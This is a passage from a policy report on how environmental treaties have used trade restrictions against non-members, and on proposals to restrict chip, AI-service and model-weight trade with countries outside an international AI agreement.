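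### Smuggling and unreported production

The trade bans could not stop members from cheating, and membership created new opportunities to cheat. Industrialised countries had to end CFC production for most purposes by the end of 1995, but developing countries could make and use CFCs until 2010. Industrialised countries could also keep producing up to 15 per cent of their former output to supply developing ones. CFCs were therefore still legal and available in some member countries after they had become scarce in others, and smugglers could profit from the difference.

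The rules also exempted recycled CFCs from the limits on production and consumption, so smugglers could evade the limits by labeling new CFCs as recycled. Most of this trade could take place between parties, and the ban on trade with non-parties did not cover it.

In 1997 the parties agreed to require a licence for every import and export of the controlled chemicals, starting in 2000 at the earliest. They also barred any country still producing a chemical after its deadline from exporting used or recycled supplies of it. But they rejected a proposal to ban trade with parties that failed to set up a licensing system, even though they had already agreed to ban trade with non-parties.

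The most serious known breach came after the 2010 deadline. Scientists noticed that atmospheric CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, was falling more slowly than it would have if production had stopped. In 2019, Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the new pollution to eastern China. China had belonged to the Protocol for more than twenty years and had reported no such production. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

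The parties can respond to a breach of the Protocol with help, a formal warning, or suspension of the country's rights. A suspended country could lose both its trade in the controlled chemicals and its financial assistance. As of 2022, according to Lundberg and colleagues, the parties had never suspended a country.

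## Where else has this been tried, and when does it backfire?

Trade pressure has worked best when outsiders depended on a market controlled by a treaty's members and had no way around the restrictions. Import bans on Atlantic tuna and port rules for oil tankers both changed what outsiders did. The treaties on wildlife and hazardous waste left outsiders ways to keep trading, which gave them less reason to join. Climate change is a harder case. No group of countries has yet put a broad tariff on those that refuse to cut emissions, and in economic models, retaliation by outsiders could break up a small group that did.

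| Treaty | What a non-party faces | How it can keep trading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic tuna convention, 1966 | A ban on its tuna, after a warning | Follow the fishing rules | Belize, Honduras and Panama changed course and later joined |
| Tanker rules (MARPOL), 1973 | The same port inspections as members | Build and equip its ships to the standard | Owners comply whether or not their country joins |
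| Endangered species (CITES), 1973 | A demand for export papers like a member's | Issue equivalent papers | Little extra reason to join |
| Hazardous waste (Basel Convention), 1989 | A ban on waste trade with members | Sign a separate agreement with a member | The United States never joined |

### Tuna

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets fishing rules for its members. In the 1990s, boats registered in Belize, Honduras and Panama fished for bluefin tuna without following these rules. This free riding was damaging because it left fewer fish for everyone else.

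ICCAT warned Belize, Honduras and Panama in 1995 that it might restrict their trade. A year later, ICCAT (1996) told its members to ban bluefin imports from Belize and Honduras until they fished by its rules and reported their catches. ICCAT adopted a similar ban for Panama. The American ban on Belize and Honduras took effect in August 1997, according to the US fisheries agency, NMFS (1997), but the United States was not importing any Atlantic bluefin from them. Japan mattered far more because it bought about 90 per cent of the world's bluefin catch, so boats shut out of Japan had almost nowhere else to sell.

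Panama joined in December 1998 and promised to comply. ICCAT (1999) then lifted its ban, despite evidence that some Panamanian boats were still undermining the rules. Honduras struck many tuna boats off its register and also joined, in January 2000 according to ICCAT (2001) or January 2001 according to ICCAT (2002). Belize revised its fishing law and began to license and monitor its fleet. ICCAT (2002) lifted the bluefin ban on Belize while noting that Belize had more to do. ICCAT's *Report for biennial period, 2024-25* (2025) lists all three countries as members at the end of 2024.

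The ICCAT case is better evidence that trade measures work than the history of the Montreal Protocol is. ICCAT named countries, each changed its policy after the ban, and ICCAT cited those changes when it lifted the restrictions. No large fund was introduced in the same years that could also explain the changes.

The effect on fishing is less certain than the effect on governments. A boat that Honduras removes from its register can keep fishing under another country's flag. ICCAT later banned bigeye tuna from Bolivia, which is landlocked, so the boats probably belonged to foreign owners who had registered them there for convenience. If boats can change flags faster than ICCAT can impose bans, each ban shifts some of the fishing to other flags, a form of leakage.

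Some of the targeted countries did not join. The bans on Bolivia and Georgia dated from 2003 or earlier, and ICCAT recommended lifting them only in 2011, as Courthouse News reported. Neither country was a member at the end of 2024. Cambodia was not a member either, although NMFS's *Atlantic Highly Migratory Species; Lifting Trade Restrictive Measures* records that ICCAT ended the ban on its bigeye tuna in 2004. A ban on fish caught by foreign boats does little harm to a government that earns only registration fees from those boats, and such a government would also gain little from joining the commission.

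ICCAT can also use the procedure against its own members, so countries cannot escape the threat of trade measures simply by joining. In September 2024, acting under its trade-measures rule, it sent Angola, a member, a formal letter about failures in reporting and implementation (ICCAT, 2024).

### Oil tankers

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, solved the problem of ships changing flags by applying its rules to the ship itself. Tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for the return voyage and then pump the oily mixture into the ocean. Governments had tried limiting these discharges, but nobody could watch a ship far out at sea. MARPOL kept discharge limits and required large new tankers to carry their ballast water in separate tanks. A later amendment required double hulls.

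An inspector can check a tank or a hull while the ship is in port. Under Article 5 of MARPOL, members may inspect visiting ships and must stop a dangerously substandard one from sailing. They must also give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own. An owner therefore cannot avoid these rules by registering a tanker in a country outside the treaty, because the ship still has to call at the same ports to load and deliver oil.

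As more ports apply the standard, tankers that fail it lose routes to tankers that meet it. Eventually it makes no sense to build the cheaper, noncompliant ship, even for an owner whose government hasn't ratified the agreement. Membership matters less here than in the Montreal Protocol because the rule applies directly to the company choosing which ship to build.

The tanker rules also avoided the detection problem that defeated the Montreal Protocol's plan for goods made with CFCs, because a port inspector can see whether a ship has separate ballast tanks. Carrying out the threat to turn away ships that broke the rules also did little harm to the port, which could usually get its oil from another ship.

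Governments can also use control of ports and markets to block a treaty. In October 2025, members of the UN's shipping agency were due to vote on adding a charge for greenhouse gas emissions to MARPOL, but they postponed the vote for a year. The United States had threatened countries that supported the charge with port fees, visa restrictions and other penalties.

### Wildlife and waste

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) requires permits for trade in listed animals and plants. Article X lets a member trade with a non-party that issues "comparable documentation", meaning papers that largely meet the treaty's requirements. A non-party that runs a proper permit system can therefore trade much as a member does. This protects the listed species but puts little pressure on the country to join.

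The rule was easy to abuse. De Anzizu describes how traders sent wildlife through non-parties to obtain papers that made an illegal shipment look legal. In 1994 the members agreed to accept a non-party's papers only if that country had told the treaty's secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for them.

The Basel Convention bars its members from trading hazardous waste with non-parties, but Article 11 lets them make separate agreements with non-parties if the terms are no less environmentally sound than the treaty's own. The United States signed the convention in 1990 but has never ratified it. It still trades waste with Canada, Mexico and other industrialised countries under such agreements, so staying out has done it little harm.

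Several things weakened the threat. The United States has the room and facilities to dispose of most of its own waste. Its neighbours wanted the trade to continue, and the treaty let each of them arrange this without asking the other members. De Anzizu also considers it a weakness that the Basel secretariat, unlike the one for CITES, has no role in checking how members deal with non-parties. An exemption is less likely to undo a ban when members grant it collectively, as the Montreal Protocol's members did for Colombia, than when each member can negotiate its own.

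### A study of 647 agreements

These cases are among the best known, perhaps because something striking happened in them. In *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic*, Morin, Laurens and colleagues (2025) studied 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015 to see whether those that restricted trade later attracted more members and adopted more amendments.

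They expected this for two reasons. A company that loses sales because its country is outside an agreement may press its government to join, as the owners of penalised tuna boats did. Companies inside the agreement that profit from its rules, such as makers of CFC substitutes, may lobby for stricter ones.

The researchers scored each agreement on an index of trade restriction from 0 to 1, based on 28 types of provision. Provisions likely to have a direct and substantial effect on trade with non-parties got a weight of 4, those with a similar effect on trade in general got 3, those with an indirect effect got 2, and vaguer ones got 1. The researchers then added up the weights, with some limits on counting similar provisions twice, and divided the total by the maximum.

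In the working version of the paper, an agreement that scored 0.1 higher on the index gained about 29 per cent more members after it took effect and about 58 per cent more amendments. These figures allow for the age and length of the agreement. Provisions that encouraged trade had no clear relationship with either outcome. About 90 per cent of a sample of 183 amendments clearly or probably improved environmental protection, so the number of amendments is a reasonable sign of whether an agreement grew stronger.

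The result for membership weakens when the researchers control for the number of original signatories. The same difference of 0.1 is then associated with about 11 per cent more new members, and the estimate is only weakly significant. Morin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the trade provisions attracted the new members or agreements of a certain starting size both attract new members and happen to contain more trade provisions.

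The deeper problem is that governments don't add trade provisions to agreements at random. Those that care strongly about a problem may both write trade restrictions into the treaty and spend years persuading others to join it. The study would then find a link even if the restrictions did nothing. *Dynamic environmental agreements and lower income countries* (Böhmelt, 2026) raises this concern about research that connects a treaty's design with its later growth.

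The index also measures something broader than the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. By the researchers' count, only 23 agreements regulate imports from non-parties and 32 regulate exports to them, while 618 restrict the extraction of some natural resource. A high score may therefore only mean that an agreement is strict in general. The study is stronger evidence that strict agreements can grow, which many people doubt, than that penalties on outsiders make them grow.

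An earlier study by three of the same researchers, *Environmental agreements as clubs* (Morin, Brandi and Schwab, 2023), complicates the explanation. If trade restrictions push outsiders to join, they should reduce members' trade with outsiders more than trade among members. The study found no such effect for restrictive provisions, although provisions encouraging trade did favour members. Its measure may have been too coarse, since a ban on Honduran bluefin could ruin a boat owner without visibly changing Honduras's trade.

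### Nordhaus's climate club

Members of a tuna treaty can penalise an outsider by banning its tuna, but a climate treaty has no such obvious target because most greenhouse gas emissions come from things that never cross a border. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a border tax on the carbon in its exports would barely affect emissions from its coal-fired power stations.

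*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a club whose members would each make polluters pay at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide, for example $25 a tonne. Members would trade freely with one another and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them. The tariff is meant to make countries join, and Nordhaus argues that outsiders deserve it because all their emissions do harm, including those from goods they use at home.

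He worked through the choice facing the United States if all other rich countries had joined, with a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of 4 per cent. The amounts are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.6 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| Total with no tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
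| Effect of a 4% tariff on trade | 36.7 | −15.6 | 52.3 |
| Total with the tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The United States does better by free riding if there is no tariff on non-members, but much better by joining if there is one. Most of the tariff's effect comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States would gain by taxing imports from the countries still outside. The penalty it would avoid accounts for only $15.6 billion. A large buyer can profit from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. Members therefore want to carry out the threat, which makes it credible, but they gain at the outsiders' expense.

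Nordhaus then simulated the choices of 15 countries and regions under four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 per cent tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff. With medium tariffs, the world's actual average carbon price was lower when the club required $100 than when it required $50, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff.

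Nordhaus's climate club depends on outsiders accepting its tariffs without imposing their own. He proposes amending international trade law to allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation, but the countries most likely to retaliate would have to agree to the amendment or respect it. China has already threatened a trade war over a milder measure, a border tax on the carbon in its exports.

### If outsiders retaliate

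Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, used the same 15 regions and let outsiders retaliate with an equal tariff. In their simple model of identical countries, as in the linked game with retaliation, tariffs help hold a group together only if it includes more than half of the countries. With 15 countries, tariffs strengthen a group of nine or more and help break up a group of seven or fewer.

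Real countries differ in size, so Hagen and Schneider also ran a detailed model of world trade and energy use. The table shows the lowest tariff they tested that could keep every region in the agreement.

| Climate damage per tonne of carbon dioxide | Outsiders do not retaliate | Outsiders retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 1% | 1% |
| $25 | 2% | 3% |
| $50 | 5% | 6% |
| $100 | 10% | More than 10% |

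Retaliation makes little difference once every country has joined a climate club, because a country that left would face a trade war with all the others. The harder part is starting one. Nordhaus estimated that the United States would gain $23 billion a year by forming a club of one with a 2 per cent tariff. When Hagen and Schneider allowed retaliation under the same conditions, the United States lost about $10 billion and China lost about $30 billion. No country would want to go first, and having no agreement was a stable outcome in every scenario.

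Tariffs could even destroy existing cooperation. In this model, a group with between about a third and three-fifths of the world economy could hold together without tariffs, though it cut emissions by only about 1 per cent. Such a group would usually collapse if it introduced tariffs and outsiders retaliated. Tariffs helped it grow only if climate damage was $12.50 a tonne, or if damage was $25 and the tariff was above 7 per cent. The smallest group that could survive retaliation had well over half of world output.

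These results favour building a large coalition before threatening outsiders, and a minimum-participation clause can secure that order. But they depend on the assumption that outsiders respond with an equal tariff on everything. A real government might do less, or might withhold something the members need, as could happen in a dispute over AI chips.

Some countries may be too large to coerce with trade measures. Hagen and Schneider cite research by Böhringer and Rutherford, who asked whether other countries could use tariffs to force the United States back into the Paris climate agreement. They found that even a trade war would not be a credible threat, because of America's power in world markets.

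### When an embargo is the wrong tool

In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled a climate agreement whose members threaten to stop trading with free riders. They divided the world into two groups of countries that differed in how much fuel they wanted and how much climate change would hurt them.

The threat of an embargo worked in only some of the simulations. In others, the embargo was unnecessary because the agreement would hold together without it, ineffective because free riders stayed out anyway, or counterproductive. The outcome depended partly on how different the two groups were.

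When the threat of a trade ban could have worked but was not credible, payments within the coalition sometimes solved the problem. If the ban would mainly hurt a few members that trade heavily with the outsider, the others can compensate them to make the threat credible.

Nordhaus is warier of payments between members. Suppose three countries gain 300 from cooperating and agree to take 100 each, but any two can change the split. Two of them can then take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can offer one of them a better deal, and so on without end. His club avoids this by asking every member for the same carbon price and making no transfers. The Montreal Protocol's fund shows that payments don't have to wreck a treaty, perhaps because the fund tied them to the measurable cost of replacing particular chemicals, which left less to bargain over.

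*The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) studies how to set the terms of a climate club when climate change and carbon taxes affect countries very unequally and any country can leave.

### What trade law allows

Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization. Its main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally forbids members to ban imports, raise tariffs above the levels they have promised, or treat one member's goods worse than another's. A trade measure against non-parties does at least one of these things, so it needs an exception.

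Article XX of the GATT allows several exceptions to its trade rules. One covers measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Another covers measures to conserve natural resources that can run out, provided that the country also restricts its own production or consumption. In either case, the country must not use the measure to discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries in the same situation, or as a disguised way to protect its own industry.

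A dispute over shrimp shows how this test works. The United States banned shrimp from countries whose boats did not protect sea turtles as its own did. In 1998, WTO judges accepted that conserving turtles was a legitimate aim but ruled against the way the United States had applied the ban, because it had negotiated seriously with only some countries and had insisted on essentially its own methods. The United States then offered talks to the countries it had neglected and accepted other methods that protected turtles equally well, and in 2001 the judges upheld the ban.

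Under WTO rules, a treaty open to all countries on the same terms is in a stronger legal position than a government acting alone. De Anzizu argues that these rules do not prevent a treaty from restricting trade with non-parties, as long as the restrictions match those that apply among members. The Montreal Protocol fits this description fairly well, because its members were phasing out the same chemicals themselves and exempted non-parties that did the same. But the WTO's judges have never ruled on a treaty's measures against non-parties, so De Anzizu's argument remains a legal opinion.

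Nordhaus's uniform tariff would be much harder to defend. It would apply equally to a product made with coal and one made with wind power, and it would penalise a country for policies unrelated to the goods at the border. He admits that it conflicts with existing law and thinks stretching an exception to cover it would damage its legitimacy, so he wants to amend the law openly. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) tries to design a WTO-compliant club with a uniform tariff.

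### Large markets and poor countries

A trade threat works because one side needs the other's market more. Belize and Honduras could not have put the same trade pressure on Japan that Japan put on them. Critics object that such measures let rich countries impose rules on poor ones, even when the rich countries caused most of the problem. A government that joins under this pressure has consented only formally.

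Economic evidence partly supports the objection. Hagen and Schneider report that border taxes on carbon shift a substantial part of the cost of cutting emissions to developing countries, because exporters there receive lower prices. In Nordhaus's simulations, South Africa joined the club under only 45 per cent of the combinations of carbon price and tariff, compared with 83 per cent for the European Union. South Africa's economy depends heavily on coal, so it often had to choose between expensive cuts and a costly penalty.

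Pressure may also produce reluctant members. Böhmelt concluded from the data on the 647 agreements that agreements are less likely to grow stricter when they have more poor members that depend heavily on trade. Such countries are the easiest to push into a treaty with a trade threat, but once they join, they have good reason to resist stronger rules that would hurt their exports.

Defenders of trade measures reply that governments can limit the unfairness by agreeing on common rules in advance. Under ICCAT's procedure, the targeted countries got a warning, a stated reason and a list of what they had to change, and members can face penalties too. A large country acting alone can skip these steps and change its demands at any time.

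The Montreal Protocol also offered financial help, which may attract members too. In the study of 647 agreements, those with a funding mechanism gained about two and a half times as many new members as similar agreements without one. This too is only an association, but it is consistent with India and China saying they needed financial help before they would join the ozone treaty.

Proposals for climate clubs now include concessions of this kind. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until they reached middle income. Under the 2026 proposal, developing countries with low emissions would have until 2055 to reach net zero, those that stayed out might face lower tariffs, and only developed countries would be asked to subsidise new technology. The largest emitters would get no concessions on tariffs or deadlines, however poor their people are, which would matter most to India.

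Poor countries have sometimes wanted trade restrictions themselves. In the talks that led to the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, developing countries sought them as the "teeth" of the agreement. In 1991, African governments banned imports of hazardous waste through their own treaty, the Bamako Convention. In 2023, the Cook Islands and Ecuador were among the governments that asked for rules on trade with non-parties in a planned treaty on plastic pollution. These governments expected the restrictions to protect them from other countries' waste and products. A country that expects only to lose exports has much less reason to see the rules as fair, even if it took part in the negotiations.

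## What trade restrictions have been proposed for countries outside an AI agreement?

Researchers have published at least five proposals for AI agreements that would restrict trade with outsiders. All five would withhold advanced AI chips. Three would also keep out outsiders' AI services, and one of those three would extend this to ordinary goods made with an outsider's AI. The proposals cover building powerful models in much more detail than publishing their weights.

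### Who would join, and what they would promise

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would have to adopt agreed rules on powerful civilian AI and show that it could enforce them. One possible rule would require developers to get a licence before using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a model. Certified countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries and could also stop selling them chips.

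The idea comes from industries such as aviation. An international body audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if that oversight falls short. The country regains access by fixing the problem, often with help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training there. The AI organisation could likewise inspect companies for a government that lacked the staff. A country would have to meet the standard but not necessarily sign a treaty. The Montreal Protocol's members exempted Colombia from trade restrictions on a similar basis.

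In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency to monitor countries' rules on the largest AI training runs. The main reward for adopting such rules would be access to chips. Under a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips.

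*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) describes an agreement with the United States and its democratic allies at its core. Members would regulate dangerous models at home, share the benefits of safe ones and stop outsiders from undermining either effort. Most countries willing to accept these commitments could join, and a member that broke them could be expelled and lose its supply of advanced chips and models.

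The benefits O'Keefe describes might include subsidised AI access, computing capacity or cash. They would serve a similar purpose to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, but O'Keefe warns that a country could accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. By contrast, a country that took the Fund's money and left the Protocol would have kept only the means to do without CFCs.

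Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have the more drastic aim of getting governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in a third country might catch up in a couple of years.

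Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would only require a licence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has more detailed trade rules. It sets the same limit on training and would also restrict research into better AI methods.

These differences affect how strong a trade threat would have to be. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations. A country loses little by licensing a few very large projects. It could lose much more by halting them, so a treaty that required a halt would need a stronger threat.

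In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, Eva B. and colleagues propose a coalition that would start with countries that cannot compete with the United States or China in AI. Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would jointly impose tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation across the group.

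| Proposal | Founding members | Main obligation | Trade withheld from outsiders | How an outsider gets it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Perhaps a few major countries | Regulate powerful civilian AI | Access to members' markets for AI products, and possibly chips | Pass an audit of its rules |
| Belfield | Countries with certified AI rules | Meet international safeguards | The most advanced chips | Meet the safeguards |
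| O'Keefe | The United States and its democratic allies | Regulate dangerous models and share benefits | Chips, large-scale cloud computing and risky weights | Accept the same commitments |
| Scher and colleagues, and the annotated treaty | The United States and China | Stop large training runs and some research | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Join and accept inspection |
| Eva B. and colleagues | Middle powers | Help prevent superintelligence | AI hardware and software, and a market for AI services | Join the inspection system |

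### When the restrictions would start, and who would impose them

The middle-power agreement is the only one of these with a clear minimum-participation clause. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of the world's population. The population threshold is about 1.6 billion people, so without China the group would need India or several other populous countries.

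That threshold is much lower than the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds of CFC consumption. It is also low compared with Hagen and Schneider's climate model, in which only groups with well over half of world output could survive retaliation. That model fits the plan's later stages better than its early ones, because a ban on a few AI products would provoke less retaliation than a tariff on everything. In the later stages, a group with a fifth of the world economy would hurt itself badly by cutting all trade with the United States or China. Eva B. and colleagues expect membership to grow before that point, but they accept that even isolation might not deter a superpower that believed it was close to winning the AI race.

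Each member of an agreement might leave the others to carry out a costly threat to restrict trade. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes a basic version of the certification scheme in which each country chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law to qualify. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem, because governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

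The Montreal Protocol used the strong version, since Article 4 obliged every party to apply the bans. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that governments would need more political will to launch such an agreement, and that if a large market left, others might follow. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by three of them (Trager, Kreps and Harack), makes an import ban one of the conditions for certification and treats a ban on exporting chips as a possible addition. Most of the other proposals give priority to restrictions on chips.

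### Chips, equipment and rented computers

The trade restrictions proposed for AI include counterparts to the Montreal Protocol's three trade bans and to a fourth ban, on goods made with CFCs, which the Protocol's members rejected in 1993.

| Trade under the Montreal Protocol | AI counterpart | Where officials could check |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs sold to non-parties | Chips, chipmaking equipment and remote computing | Factories, borders and data centres |
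| CFCs bought from non-parties | AI services sold by outsiders | Providers' accounts, contracts and payments |
| Products containing CFCs | Devices or software containing an outsider's model | The product's files, if inspectors can read them |
| Goods made with CFCs | Goods or documents made with an outsider's model | The maker's own records |

Chips are the easiest item to check because they are physical objects, they come from few factories, and customs officers can stop them before they reach a buyer. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would have an international agency track every new AI chip from the factory to an approved data centre. Members would give the agency 14 days' notice before moving chips and update their registers at least every 90 days.

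Under that treaty, the agency would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. It would judge each sale of chipmaking equipment separately, even between members. The If Anyone Builds It notes explain that equipment is treated more strictly because chips are useful for only a few years, while a country could join, build a chip factory, leave and produce chips for many years. The Montreal Protocol was more lenient about production technology, since it only required members to discourage exports of it to non-parties.

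Chips are harder to control once they have been exported. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing export controls depend on governments being able to check how buyers use chips, notice shipments diverted through third countries and stop restricted customers from renting equivalent computers. The controls do not provide these abilities. Belfield's plan would add a serial number for every advanced chip, a central registry and random audits, followed later by security features inside the chips.

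A chip ban also fails if one producing country keeps selling. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from existing export-control groups, whose members agree not to make a sale that another member has refused. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that an international council decide which chips to control and how many each class of buyer could have.

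A country outside the agreement that cannot buy chips might still rent them. The annotated treaty would allow this, because the rented chips would be in member countries, where inspectors could check that nobody was using them for prohibited training. Data centres are a good place to check because the operator knows how many chips each customer is using, even if it does not know what the customer is computing. Trager and colleagues would license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and forbid them to serve unlicensed developers.

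Because the chip ban allows rentals, it is better at preventing dangerous training than at persuading countries to join. Hospitals and banks in a non-member country could keep using AI on a member's computers, so that country's government would feel less pressure to join. The treaty's drafters say that members could go further and bar outsiders from renting chips or using AI models remotely. O'Keefe's agreement would control large amounts of cloud computing from the start.

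Blocking only some people from using a model remotely is hard. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. A treaty could make this easier by giving companies time to prepare and by restricting customers based on the country they are in rather than their nationality. Companies would still have to detect customers who hid their location or bought access through somebody else.

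Gomes prefers an international standard for secure hardware to a blunt embargo, and cites an American programme, created in 2007, that lets approved foreign buyers receive sensitive goods without a separate licence for each shipment if they accept monitoring and limits on use. In an AI agreement, a similar arrangement could exempt a trustworthy company in a non-member country from the restrictions, but it would also give that company less reason to press its government to join.

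### Services sold by outsiders

MIRI suggests banning imports of AI services from countries outside its proposed agreement and blacklisting those services. The import ban would work like the Montreal Protocol's ban on importing CFCs. MIRI warns that without these restrictions, competitors with lower safety costs could undercut companies that follow the rules, and those companies would then lobby their governments not to join.

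Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI work becomes cheap, checking it becomes the main constraint. A company can profit by skipping the checks while the public bears much of the risk. They want liability rules that make companies pay for the harm they may cause, so that careless companies do not drive out careful ones.

If only some countries adopted those rules, a company elsewhere could avoid the cost and still sell its services in the countries that had. A digital border measure could charge the foreign company for the risk or require proof that it had checked its systems. Like a border tax on carbon, this would prevent leakage but might not make a government join.

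Customs officers cannot stop an AI service at the border because it is not a physical good, and existing import laws may not cover it. Fues and Garg (2026), in *AI and Section 337 Investigations*, explain that an American law against unfair imports applies only to "articles", so the agency in charge generally has no authority over intangible digital imports. A government would need other powers, such as the power to stop local businesses from buying the service or payment companies from handling its fees.

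A blacklist is fairly easy to apply to a well-known foreign company, but much less useful when that company has published its model's weights. A local business can then run the model on its own computers and sell access to it without any service crossing the border. To cover such sales, the members would have to restrict AI according to where it was trained, not where the seller is based.

### Products that contain a model, or that somebody made with one

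Trager and colleagues propose a rule based on where a model was trained. Their broadest version would require any AI used in developing a product to come from a certified country. It would cover a car with a model from an uncertified country in its dashboard, and also a car whose engineers used such a model to design the brakes.

Officials would have some chance of enforcing a trade restriction on a car whose dashboard uses an AI model stored in the car's computer. An inspector with access to the files could compare the model with known ones, but would need the maker's cooperation because the maker might have encrypted the files or altered the model. If the dashboard instead sends questions to a distant server, the car contains no model, and inspectors would have to investigate the service.

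Nothing in the finished brakes shows which AI model the engineers used, or whether they used one at all. The same is true of a contract, a medicine or an ordinary computer program. This problem also defeated the Montreal Protocol's proposed ban on goods made with CFCs.

The problem is worse for AI in one respect, because published models are available everywhere. CFCs were scarce and expensive in countries that had joined the ozone treaty, so it made sense to suspect electronics from countries that hadn't. But an engineer in a certified country can download a model from an uncertified one as easily as anyone else, so knowing where a car was made wouldn't help much in working out where the AI used to make it came from. Members would have to inspect their own companies as closely as foreign ones.

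Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They describe how the timber trade tracks certified wood through the supply chain, and point to digital marks that show who owns a file and whether anyone has changed it. These methods can help an honest company prove that it used an approved model, but they cannot prove that its staff never consulted another one.

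A narrower rule would be more practical. Members could list a few products in which a dangerous or unreliable model would matter most and require the makers of those products to keep records, much as the Montreal Protocol's members listed refrigerators and aerosols. However, a short list would put less pressure on countries outside the agreement.

### What the proposals provide on weight release

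O'Keefe suggests extending export controls to the weights of models known to present a large risk. A rule against exporting weights to countries outside the agreement would in effect forbid publishing them, because published weights are available in every country at once. His proposed agreement would also set clear rules on whether and how developers could deploy dangerous models, and would leave less capable models to each country's own laws.

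The certification scheme would work through licences. Developers of powerful models would have to follow guidance on sharing them and protect the weights against unauthorised copying. In Belfield's plan, regulators might eventually decide whether a company could release a high-risk model. A country that let its developers ignore these rules could lose its certificate and its access to chips. The penalty would depend on the country's whole system of regulation, so members could act before a dangerous release.

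The MIRI proposal limits the release of models mainly by stopping developers from training new ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, both of which have published weights. Both figures are above the proposed limit, so a developer in a member country could not train another model on that scale.

The first twelve articles of the annotated treaty forbid members to publish banned research, but they do not specifically ban publishing the weights of a permitted model or one that predates the treaty. A user in a member country could also train a downloaded model further, using up to 10²³ calculations, although any run above 10²² would have to be reported to the agency.

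The middle-power plan's export controls on software could cover model weights, but the plan escalates penalties in response to dangerous research and development. A country that published a powerful model it had already built might therefore not cross a new red line, even though the release would make the model available to everyone.

If trade measures failed to stop a country from developing superintelligence, *Article XII* of the annotated treaty would let members sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or use military force as a last resort. Members would have to end such action once inspectors confirmed that the dangerous work had stopped, or the country had surrendered the chips. They would promise not to retaliate against one another for these actions, but a country outside the treaty would not be bound by that promise. MIRI would also require a departing member to help neutralise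 its large chip clusters over 12 months, so that it could not leave with the hardware it had acquired as a member.

### Services law and security exceptions

World Trade Organization rules treat chips and AI services differently. Chips are goods, so they fall under the GATT, which generally prohibits both import and export bans. Services fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which lets each government choose which services to open to foreign suppliers. Even in services it has not opened, a government generally has to treat suppliers from all WTO members alike. A government that has not opened its market to AI services could therefore refuse all foreign ones, but it would need an exception to refuse only those from countries outside an AI agreement.

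The GATS restricts a government less when it stops its own companies from serving foreign customers, because the treaty's main rules protect foreign suppliers. A ban on renting computers to non-parties would therefore face fewer legal obstacles than a ban on buying AI services from them.

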